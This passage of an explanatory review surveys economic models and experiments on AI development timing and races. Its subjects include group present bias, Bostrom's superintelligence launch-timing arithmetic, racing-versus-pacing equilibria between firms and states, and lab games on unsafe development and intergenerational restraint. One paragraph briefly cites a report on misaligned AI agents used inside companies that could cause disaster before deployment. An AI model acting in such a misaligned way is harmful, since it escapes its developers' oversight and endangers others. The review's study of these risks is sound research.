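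| Option | Worth to the impatient director | Worth to the patient director | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 next year | 7 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| 10 next year | 5 | 9 | 7.0 |
| 14 in two years | 3.5 | 11.34 | 7.42 |

The board takes 10 now over 14 next year, but it prefers 14 in two years to 10 next year. So it plans to be patient from next year on. When next year comes, the choice is again between 10 at once and 14 a year later, and the board takes the 10. In the same way, a board might release one AI model quickly, sincerely plan a longer safety test for the next, and then release that one quickly too. So if a board breaks a promise to be careful, that is weak evidence that the promise was dishonest.

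The reversal happens because the impatient director cares so little about distant years that the patient director's preferences dominate when the board compares those years. The board discounts the first year at 43% and the second at 32%, and the rate eventually falls to nearly 11%. Jackson and Yariv call this pattern present bias. In their laboratory study, most people who chose on behalf of such groups also showed it.

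Averaging isn't the only rule with this problem. Jackson and Yariv consider any rule that gives each possible plan a score, where small changes in a plan change the score smoothly. They ask whether such a rule can meet three conditions when members discount at different rates:

- **Unanimity.** If every member prefers one plan to another, so does the group.
- **No dictator.** The group's choices don't simply follow one member's preferences.
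- **Time consistency.** Moving two plans back by the same number of years doesn't change which one the group prefers, and neither do years in which the plans are identical.

They prove that no such rule meets all three. Majority voting has a different problem. Unless the available plans are very limited, a majority may prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A.

*Time consistency* has another meaning, which offers a partial solution. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes keeping to a plan from judging the same choice in the same way whatever the date. The two are equivalent for an individual with a constant discount rate, but a group can do the first without the second. The board could agree now to keep using today's valuations, so that when year one arrives it still prefers 14 in year two to 10 in year one.

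This solution shifts power to the patient director. His weight in the decision rises from 50% to 64% after one year and to 95% after five, so the impatient director has more and more reason to reopen the agreement. A plan to test future AI models more carefully would therefore need a binding commitment, such as a law or a contract that is expensive to break.

### People who cannot afford to wait

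Some people have a short horizon because they don't expect to live long, and this may give them a good reason to want advanced AI sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, if only people now alive count. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would bring medicine that raises this to 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. A failed launch would kill everyone. If x is the probability of failure, launching at once gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

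(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Waiting may be better than either if it makes the launch safer. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 50%, safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth every year, and the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Bostrom's formula then gives a best wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. Another year would reduce it by about two more percentage points, which is no longer enough to make up for the deaths in that year. The table applies the same formula to people with different life expectancies.

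| Years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk of failure at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |

Bostrom expects poor people to favour speed as well, because they have less to lose and more to gain. On these assumptions, some people with little say should want less caution, although the common claim about AI tends to rest on the assumption that they would want more. A healthy and wealthy company leader should prefer a longer wait than they do, unless he wants profit or glory.

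A short life expectancy favours launching sooner, but a high discount rate can either lengthen or shorten the best wait. At 3%, most of the extra centuries of life count for little, so the best wait for the average person grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The highest risk at which launching at once beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. But if life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the same 3% would shorten the best wait from 9.2 to 6.7 years, because impatient people would want the improvement sooner.

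These short waits depend heavily on leaving out future people. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. The best wait then rises from 9.4 to about 38 years, if safety research can keep up its pace for that long, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 0.9%. The deaths of people now alive no longer count against waiting, except through the chance that humanity dies out. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile from this point of view if they made extinction less likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

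Critics have objected more to the choice of standard than to the arithmetic. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and has hardly any relevance to policy. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that this standard is correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as a case for speeding up AI development, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes in the paper that it does not by itself support any particular policy.

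Even if future people don't count, the 97% figure is flawed because it comes from an average, which ignores how the extra years are shared out. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 to 56 years, but few people would accept it. Bostrom's later models give less weight to each further year of life, which makes waiting more attractive.

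He suggests developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. This depends more on his assumption that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system than on his leaving out future people. If most of the important safety work has to happen before the system is finished, rushing to finish it would be a mistake for people alive today too.

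Differences in time horizon could also make a pause last forever. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation may prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new generation has its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

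## Models of AI races

Competition can prevent a pause in AI development or end one. A company in a race may neglect long-term harm even if its leaders are patient, know the risk and would suffer from it themselves. Several models show how this happens, but their results differ on whether companies take more care when they can watch each other.

### Giving up safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first very powerful AI:

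1. Each of n teams has a capability c somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses, once, a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so care slows a team down.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A successful winner gets 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. When a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

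When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety. Each team chooses only once, so the model has no discount rate. Each team also knows exactly how much risk it is taking. How much safety the teams give up depends on what they know about capabilities. One example has two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

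s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. In the example s is exactly 1, so there is no risk.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In the example this is x/2, so a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3. Weak teams take the largest risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. The overall risk of disaster in the example is 33%.

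If every team knows every other team's capability, the outcome depends on the gap between the two best teams. A leader that is 0.4 ahead can choose a safety level as high as 0.4, because its rival could overtake it only by giving up all safety, which would make a disaster certain. If the leader chose 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The leader therefore has less room for safety when the race is closer. The overall risk of disaster is 42%.

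The table applies the three formulas to other cases.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is never at its most dangerous when teams know no team's capability, including their own. It is less clear whether teams should know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own. Knowing both makes the race safer in the third row, where enmity is low and cutting safety helps a team a lot. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and the strongest of many teams is rarely weak.

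Teams in this model neglect safety even though they are neither short-sighted nor unaware of the danger. A team with an enmity of 1 takes the full harm of a disaster into account, but it considers a rival's success just as bad, so it has nothing left to lose if the rival is about to succeed. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend reducing enmity, for example through joint projects or shared discoveries.

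Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study another way to do this. Companies would promise to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, so that losing the race would be less bad. Suppose the two teams in the first row know each other's capabilities, each pledges half the prize, and both value a dollar given to these causes at 60% of a dollar they keep. By the paper's formulas, the risk falls from 42% to 28%, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40. The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no team would lose by signing first. But a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money.

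### Two firms that can respond to each other

Real companies make such choices repeatedly and can react to their rivals. After several company leaders called for pacing in September 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government help.

In this model, each firm can change its development speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

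A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns a yearly profit of

exp(αA − βB)

Racing for a year raises a firm's own profit at the rate α and lowers its rival's at the rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both race than if neither does.

The simplest case has a constant hazard, λ, which is the yearly rate at which disasters strike whenever a firm is above the threshold. Suppose that the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year, and they face no risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a discount rate of r, the two courses are worth the following multiples of current yearly profit:

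- joint pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- joint racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Joint pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

If g = 0.5, α = 0.20 and β = 0.10, this cutoff is 5% a year. At a hazard of 8% and a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, while racing is worth 7.7 years.

### Why one firm may still race

Even at a hazard of 8%, each firm may still race if it expects the other to. If only one firm slowed down, the danger would remain because its rival would still be above the threshold. The slower firm's profit would stop growing, and its prospects would be worth 4.3 years of profit instead of 7.7.

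A firm that is slightly ahead has more influence, because by pacing along the threshold it can keep both firms safe until the rival catches up. The slowdown costs it (1 − g)α in profit growth, or 10% a year. If the rival slowed down too, the leader would regain (1 − g)β, or 5%, because a slower rival takes less of its business. A leader whose rival always races doesn't regain this 5%, so it will slow down only if the hazard is above 10%.

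These two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions.

| Hazard above the threshold | Racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Yes | No |
| 5% to 10% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10% a year | No | Yes |

In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. Here each firm's strategy depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, the leader slows down when it benefits from doing so, and firms that are level at the threshold advance along it together.

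Between 5% and 10%, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. An agreement could help, because both would prefer to pace. They could also agree to pace until one of them starts racing, and then to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain pacing whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing.

At a yearly hazard below 5%, an agreement between the firms wouldn't help, because both earn more by racing together. The public might strongly disagree with that choice, since racing for 20 years at a hazard of 4% a year gives a 55% chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of society's losses. So in this example, the firms neglect the risk below 5% because they don't bear society's losses, and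 between 5% and 10% because they are racing each other.

Faster safety research favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because firms that pace give up less growth. But the firms may start too far past the threshold. At a hazard of 8%, level firms that are more than about 1.1 years of full-speed progress past it keep racing even in the pacing equilibrium, because they would have to pause for more than 2.3 years before the threshold caught up, and would be in danger throughout.

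The 5% figure is illustrative and depends heavily on how fast capability raises profits. With α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs would be 50% and 100% a year. The model would also need a discount rate above 100%, because otherwise endless racing without a disaster would be infinitely valuable. It therefore suits an industry with moderate growth better than one whose profits multiply every year.

### When patience makes a difference

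In the constant-hazard case, the discount rate doesn't appear in either cutoff, so making firms more patient would not move them from one region to another. Patient firms care more about a disaster in ten years, but they also care more about the extra profits racing would bring by then, and the two effects cancel out.

Patience matters if the danger grows as the firms get further past the threshold. Suppose that the hazard starts at zero and rises by two percentage points with every year of racing. Fudenberg and Koh convert a rising hazard into an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. With g = 0.5, α = 0.20 and β = 0.10 as before, their formula gives these results:

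| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10.6% | Pacing only |
| 15% | 9.6% | Racing and pacing |
| 30% | 6.4% | Racing and pacing |
| 50% | 4.2% | Racing only |

An impatient firm gives most weight to the early years of the race, when the hazard is still low. A manager who demands a return of 50% a year, as in the example from Stein's model, would race in cases where very patient owners would want to go more slowly. Short time horizons and racing can therefore reinforce each other. But firms that discount at 15% may still race if each expects the other to, so longer horizons alone might not prevent a race.

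### Progress that rivals cannot see

A company can use a new AI system internally before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of L years between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, a capability is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger until it is deployed.

A firm can cheat on a pacing arrangement because its rival takes time to find out. If the firm races in secret for two years while its rival paces at half speed, it builds a lead equal to one year of full-speed progress. The rival will start racing when it finds out, but it can't go faster than the cheat, so it never catches up. A longer lag before the rival finds out makes the lead bigger.

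In the constant-hazard example, with a discount rate of 15%, pacing survives a lag of up to:

- 1.0 year if the hazard is 5.5%
- 2.1 years if it is 6%
- 8.2 years if it is 8%

Firms can sustain pacing with any lag if the hazard is above 10%, and can't sustain it at all if the hazard is below 5%. A lag of a few months would therefore matter only if the hazard were just above 5%, although it would matter more if profits grew faster. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator of AI systems, such as METR, work inside the company.

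Their assumption that a system is harmless until the company deploys it is doubtful. METR itself published a report in May 2026 on the risks of misaligned AI agents that companies use internally. If a hidden system can cause a disaster, a company that cheats puts itself in danger sooner, which might deter it from cheating. But its rival could also be in danger without knowing it.

### Does it help to know what rivals are doing?

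Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it can make pacing easier. The results are compatible because the models differ in what the firms learn and how the firms can respond.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose a safety level once. A team that discovers a close rival has reason to cut safety, and it has no chance to offer restraint in exchange for the rival's. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn what their rivals have been doing and can respond. A firm that holds back knows its rival will notice if it starts racing, and the rival's response makes racing less profitable.

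Both models assume that a disaster hurts every competitor, but they differ in what a losing firm still has to protect. With an enmity of 1, a losing team gets nothing whether its rival succeeds or causes a disaster, so it will take almost any risk to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind still earns some profit, which a disaster would end. Whether information helps may therefore depend partly on whether companies expect a losing firm to stay in business.

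An evaluator inside a company could create both effects, because a report on a rival's hidden progress also reveals how close the race is. The evaluator might avoid some of the danger by confirming only that the company has kept to an agreed pace.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that race until they stop for good, with the danger growing only while the leading firm advances. If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond the point where it would want to stop if its rival stood still, because a firm that stops there knows that the other will follow immediately. But if the news travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because the first to stop would fall behind for a long time.

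Trust complicates this. Suppose that each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival never stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example the hazard is very high, with a 63% chance of disaster within a year of racing. The outcome depends on how long it takes, on average, to learn that the other firm has stopped:

- *More than about 2.3 years.* Rational firms can agree to stop on the same day, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would take too long and be too dangerous.
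- *Between about 7 months and 2.3 years.* Each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof. So neither stops, and disaster is certain.
- *Less than about 7 months.* A firm can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

A small improvement in monitoring could thus destroy an agreement that a larger improvement would have made stable. This happens only at certain levels of trust, and only if stopping is permanent, because a company that has merely paused can start again if its rival doesn't stop too.

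### Rivalry between states

Governments may fear losing to a rival state more than a company fears losing customers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this fear a state's whole objective by defining the state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all or most of the mental work that people do.) A state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both states reduce safety work to the minimum. The formula doesn't include catastrophe. The paper justifies this omission by treating defeat by an opponent as immediate and the danger from misaligned AI as coming later. In effect, the model assumes that states are short-sighted, so it can't show that rivalry alone would make far-sighted states race.

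*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers two players who are already racing to deploy AGI, and finds that the risk of catastrophe deters neither of them. Suppose that deployment brings ruin with a probability of 30%, whoever deploys first. A player that waits still faces the 30%, and will also be dominated if its rival's system works. Because the risk is the same whether a player deploys or waits, it does not affect the decision, however large the catastrophe is and however patient the players are. Tan concludes that smaller disasters would not serve as an effective warning either.

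Tan suggests sharing the prize, or making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice the loss that ruin would cause one player. The liability would have to deter deployment in advance, since Tan accepts that nobody could enforce it after an extinction.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues more hopefully that states could support a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Winning after racing carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states, while winning after pausing carries no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm a catastrophe does to each state on the same scale.

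When the two states are equally capable and the loser of the race gets nothing, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give the following thresholds, if small differences in capability matter a lot:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, a state will pause if it expects its rival to pause, and race if it expects its rival to race.
- Above 8.9, a state will pause even if its rival races.

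The first threshold falls to about 0.8 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win. But a large lead can undo a moratorium. Suppose C is 3, high enough for equal states to agree to pause. If one state gets so far ahead that it would win 88% of races in which both made the same choice, it would pause whatever its rival did. Its rival would then race, because cutting corners would be its best chance of overtaking.

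Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues mainly about whether one state's restraint can reduce the danger. In Tan's model it can't, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model a state that pauses may still win, and win safely. Tan accepts that restraint can be stable if players can choose it before the race begins, and cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which this happens when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. So if a race is already under way, a state's willingness to pause may depend on whether it believes its rival could still stop.

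The case for a moratorium is somewhat weaker than the title of Roussel and colleagues' preprint suggests. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The pause in the model also still lets either state eventually win, so it resembles careful development more than a ban. A real ban would remove that chance of winning and might be harder to sustain.

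Between 1.6 and 8.9, a state also needs some reason to trust its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and a rival that may attack first for fear of losing its sovereignty. The leading state can try to signal beforehand that it won't abuse the advantage, and the signal partly determines how much it would gain from doing so. A promise that it could break without penalty would give the rival little reason to hold back, for the same reason that a regulator can't simply rely on a developer's advice when it can't verify it.

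Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single player with no elections, but acknowledge that a ruling party may put staying in office ahead of the country's long-run interest. Suppose a government expects the advantage of winning to come during its own term and a catastrophe to come later, so it counts only half of C. Two equal states with such governments would agree to pause only if C were above 3.2, instead of 1.6.

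## Laboratory experiments

The models of races and time horizons describe what people would do if they reasoned correctly. In an experiment, researchers can have real people play for money under similar rules. They can then change one rule and see whether behaviour changes, which nobody can do with AI companies or governments.

### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". The rules were as follows:

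1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player 1 step forward, and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
2. Unsafe also earns 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival does.
3. After the fifth round and every later one, the race ends with a probability of 20%. It lasts nine rounds on average.
4. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players are level, each gets 50.
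5. The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. Tied players both face this risk, but a loser does not.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. The table shows a player's expected earnings, in points, from a nine-round race in which neither player changes course.

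| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At 90%, they do far worse, so both have a strong reason to want restraint. But a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe still earns a little more by choosing Unsafe too.

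Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and 340 of them finished. The main analysis covers the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made after the first round. The average age of these participants was 28.5.

The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitude to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. They had measured this attitude beforehand by asking each person to choose one of six coin-flip gambles. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and those who preferred riskier gambles did not choose it significantly more often.

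At a maximum risk of 10%, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that the size of the risk matters somewhat. But the researchers added this group only after seeing how the others behaved. Its makeup was also different, with 69% of its members coming from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in choices is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

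### What the exploratory analyses found

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the choices. Such exploratory analyses can suggest hypotheses, but anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance. The table gives the two main patterns as logistic regression coefficients, where a positive number means that Unsafe becomes more likely. They apply to a player who chose Safe in the previous round, and the second row also assumes that the rival chose Safe in that round.

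| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Exploratory model | Exploratory model, adding the player's first choice | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

A coefficient of 0.607 means that a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of a player choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. The coefficient is less than half as large in the preregistered model, which allows for lasting differences between pairs. Some of the apparent response to the rival may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to choose Unsafe throughout.

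The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title. The coefficient of −0.296 means that if a level player has a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, a player one step behind has a 57% chance. This result is statistically significant (p < 0.05) only in the model that includes the player's first choice. It also depends on the players' last choices. After a player has chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the same model gives a coefficient of +0.170, so players further ahead would be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

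The rules may explain why some players took risks when behind. A player who expects to lose can earn an extra 1.4 points a round by choosing Unsafe, with no danger of a setback, so these players may have been making a sensible calculation rather than acting out of fear of falling behind. An AI company that trails its rivals, however, can still cause an accident and have to pay for it.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, but their experiment didn't vary that pressure. Every player had a rival and could win the same prize. A comparison with people who develop a technology alone, or who share the prize, would test the effect of competition more directly. The researchers also acknowledge that their regressions show associations, not the effect of one move on the next. Replacing the people with language models wouldn't answer the question,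 because in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues found that models with similar rates of Unsafe choices reacted differently to their rivals.

The experiment also can't show whether people neglect harm to others or harm in the distant future. The risk fell entirely on the player who took it, and any setback came at the end of a session of about 20 minutes. It does show that many people accept a large risk to themselves when speed is rewarded, even if they know its exact probability.

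### Taking from the next group

An earlier experiment by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, reported in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), tested choices that harmed other people. Groups of five, called generations, played one after another, and each group could leave something for the next or take everything.

The first group started with a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. There was an 80% chance that another group would follow. Members earned $0.50 for taking part and up to $1 more for the units they took, so taking a fair share of 10 units meant giving up half the possible bonus.

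Nobody can gain from leaving units behind, because later groups cannot repay earlier ones. A selfish player therefore takes 20 units, however patient they are. The game tests how people treat harm to later groups, not whether they are short-sighted.

Hauser and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and started 20 pools under each of several rules:

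- *No regulation.* Each member decides how much to take.
- *Full vote.* Each member proposes an amount, and everyone takes the median, which is the middle proposal of the five.
- *Partial vote.* Three members of every group take the median of their own three proposals. The other two take what they like.

| Rule | First groups that left a full pool | All groups that left a full pool |
|---|---|---|
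| No regulation | 4 of 20 | 6 of 96 (6%) |
| Partial vote | 14 of 20 | 32 of 99 (32%) |
| Full vote | 20 of 20 | 74 of 74 (100%) |

Groups that inherited an empty pool count as failures in the last column, although they had nothing to decide. Without regulation, only 26 of the 96 groups started with a full pool, and none of these was the fourth group in its sequence. Six of the 26 preserved the pool.

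Without regulation, 68% of players held back, taking 10 units or less, but a single member who takes 20 can ruin the pool unless others take less than their share. If all five members have to hold back and each does so with a probability of 68%, the group succeeds about 15% of the time (0.68⁵).

A full vote needs only three of the five people to hold back. If each has a 68% chance of doing so, at least three hold back about 81% of the time. People also held back more often when they voted, with 88% of voters proposing 10 units or less. At that rate, at least three of five hold back about 99% of the time. Hauser and colleagues think some people are willing to hold back only if others do, and that a binding vote reassures them.

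The partial vote gave less protection because two people could ignore it. If the three voters take 10 units each and one of the others takes 20, the fifth person must take nothing for the pool to survive. Losses were also permanent, so even a moderate risk in each group added up. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games by drawing repeatedly on the choices people had made. After 15 generations, 84% of the pools survived under a full vote, but only 1.5% did under a partial one. A safety agreement that leaves out some AI companies could fail in the same way if any one company can cause the harm the agreement is meant to prevent.

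The full vote also worked fairly well when restraint meant giving up more or when later groups were less likely to exist. In four such variants, at least 71% of groups left a full pool. In one of them, a group could take only 30 units without exhausting the pool.

Future groups had no vote, so their share depended on the voters' goodwill. If most members had been selfish, the same rule would have obliged everyone to take 20. The result supports binding majority decisions only where most voters care about those who come later. Everyone also knew exactly how much the group could safely take, whereas people who disagree about the risks of AI might each propose a different limit.

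Hauser and colleagues also compared 128 countries and found that more democratic ones tend to score higher on an index of sustainable energy, though they describe this evidence as preliminary and correlational. The index also rewards secure and affordable energy, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that voters made sacrifices for future generations.

### Choosing for people who differ in patience

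Directors and ministers mostly decide for other people, some more patient than others. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) studied this by asking participants to act as planners, each choosing a stream of payments for several others.

Participants' patience is hard to measure. Someone who accepts $10 today instead of $12 next month may be impatient, or may simply be short of cash. Someone else may wait because a bank would pay less interest. Jackson and Yariv therefore assigned discount rates to the recipients. In one method, blue tokens stood for money now, red tokens for money one period later and grey tokens for money two periods later. For a recipient with a discount factor of 0.9, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one 0.9 cents and a grey one 0.81 cents.

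A planner who tries to maximize the recipients' combined payment will sometimes reverse a choice when both options are delayed, like the board with one patient and one impatient director. About three quarters of the planners showed this present bias, and fewer than 2% chose consistently. The rest either showed the opposite bias or were inconsistent in a way that depended on the situation. Just under a third of all planners chose as if they cared only about the combined payment, while the others also tried to keep payments roughly equal.

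These results fit Jackson and Yariv's theorem about groups whose members discount differently. A planner who shows present bias need not be impatient, because each choice may be the one the recipients value more in total. A minister who keeps postponing a costly safety measure might likewise be trying to satisfy both patient and impatient voters. An observer would need to know what those voters want to tell whether the minister is short-termist.

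The experiment covers only part of such a decision. The tokens represent delay through exchange rates, so a planner can treat the task as arithmetic. The planner doesn't have to picture a harm 30 years away or explain to voters why they should pay now to prevent it. The planner also knows how the recipients value each payment, which a minister has to guess.

### From small sums to companies and governments

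Participants in the race could earn a bonus of at most £5, and those in the pool game could earn at most $1. People may be more generous when generosity costs 50 cents than when it costs a company billions. Hauser and colleagues point to earlier studies of four other games, in which online players with small stakes behaved about as generously as laboratory players with stakes roughly ten times higher. These studies suggest that raising the stakes from $1 to $10 might not change behavior much, but they are weak evidence about decisions as large as a founder's $280 million share sale.

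Executives and ministers also differ from the participants because they have competed for their positions. That competition might select people who enjoy racing, or people patient enough to build a career over decades. If only 40% of such people were willing to hold back, a group of five would include at least three of them about 32% of the time, compared with 81% for the unregulated players in the experiment. Requiring three people to hold back instead of all five would still help, but most votes would favour racing.

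The players were anonymous and decided within minutes. Company leaders have advisers, lawyers and a reputation to protect, which may make them more careful, but they also have investors and colleagues who may press them to hurry. Some players may also avoid a button marked "UNSAFE" that they would press if it were marked "fast", and real companies rarely have to label their choices unsafe.

Cohen, Ericson and colleagues explain in *Measuring Time Preferences* (2016) that the choices between earlier and later payments used to measure patience in experiments depend partly on things other than how much people value the future. A student's choice between $10 now and $12 next month is therefore a poor guide to how a minister would weigh a disaster in 2056.

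The experiments are more useful for testing general claims about what causes people to neglect those who come later. In the pool game, all five members of a group had equal power and the same information, yet they usually ruined the pool unless a vote bound them. So this neglect doesn't require unequal power or information among those who decide. People also do not always ignore those who come after them, since two-thirds of players held back without regulation.

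None of the three experiments gave one player relevant facts that another lacked, so they did not test the claim about unequal information. Researchers could run a more direct test by changing one feature of the race game at a time. They could make the setback fall on a stranger, delay it by a year, hide it from the other player, or remove the rival. If players became reckless only when the harm was delayed, short time horizons would be the more likely explanation. Recklessness only when the harm fell on a stranger would suggest that players take such risks because someone else bears the harm. Running the same test with executives would also show whether they behave like the usual participants.

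## Field studies of firms and elected governments

Researchers can't randomly assign the timing of elections or executives' share sales, but they can look for cases in which a near-term reward varied for reasons unrelated to long-term investment, and check whether that investment varied with it.

### Listed and private firms

In Stein's model, managers sacrifice later profit because they care about today's share price. Private firms have no daily share price, so *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compares them with listed firms of similar size in the same industries. Its data on private US firms cover more than 400,000 firm-years (one firm in one year) between 2001 and 2011.

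The private firms invested substantially more than similar listed firms, although a stock market listing gives access to cheaper capital. Their investment also responded about four times as strongly to changes in investment opportunities. If better prospects led a private firm to invest another $4 million, a similar listed firm would add about $1 million.

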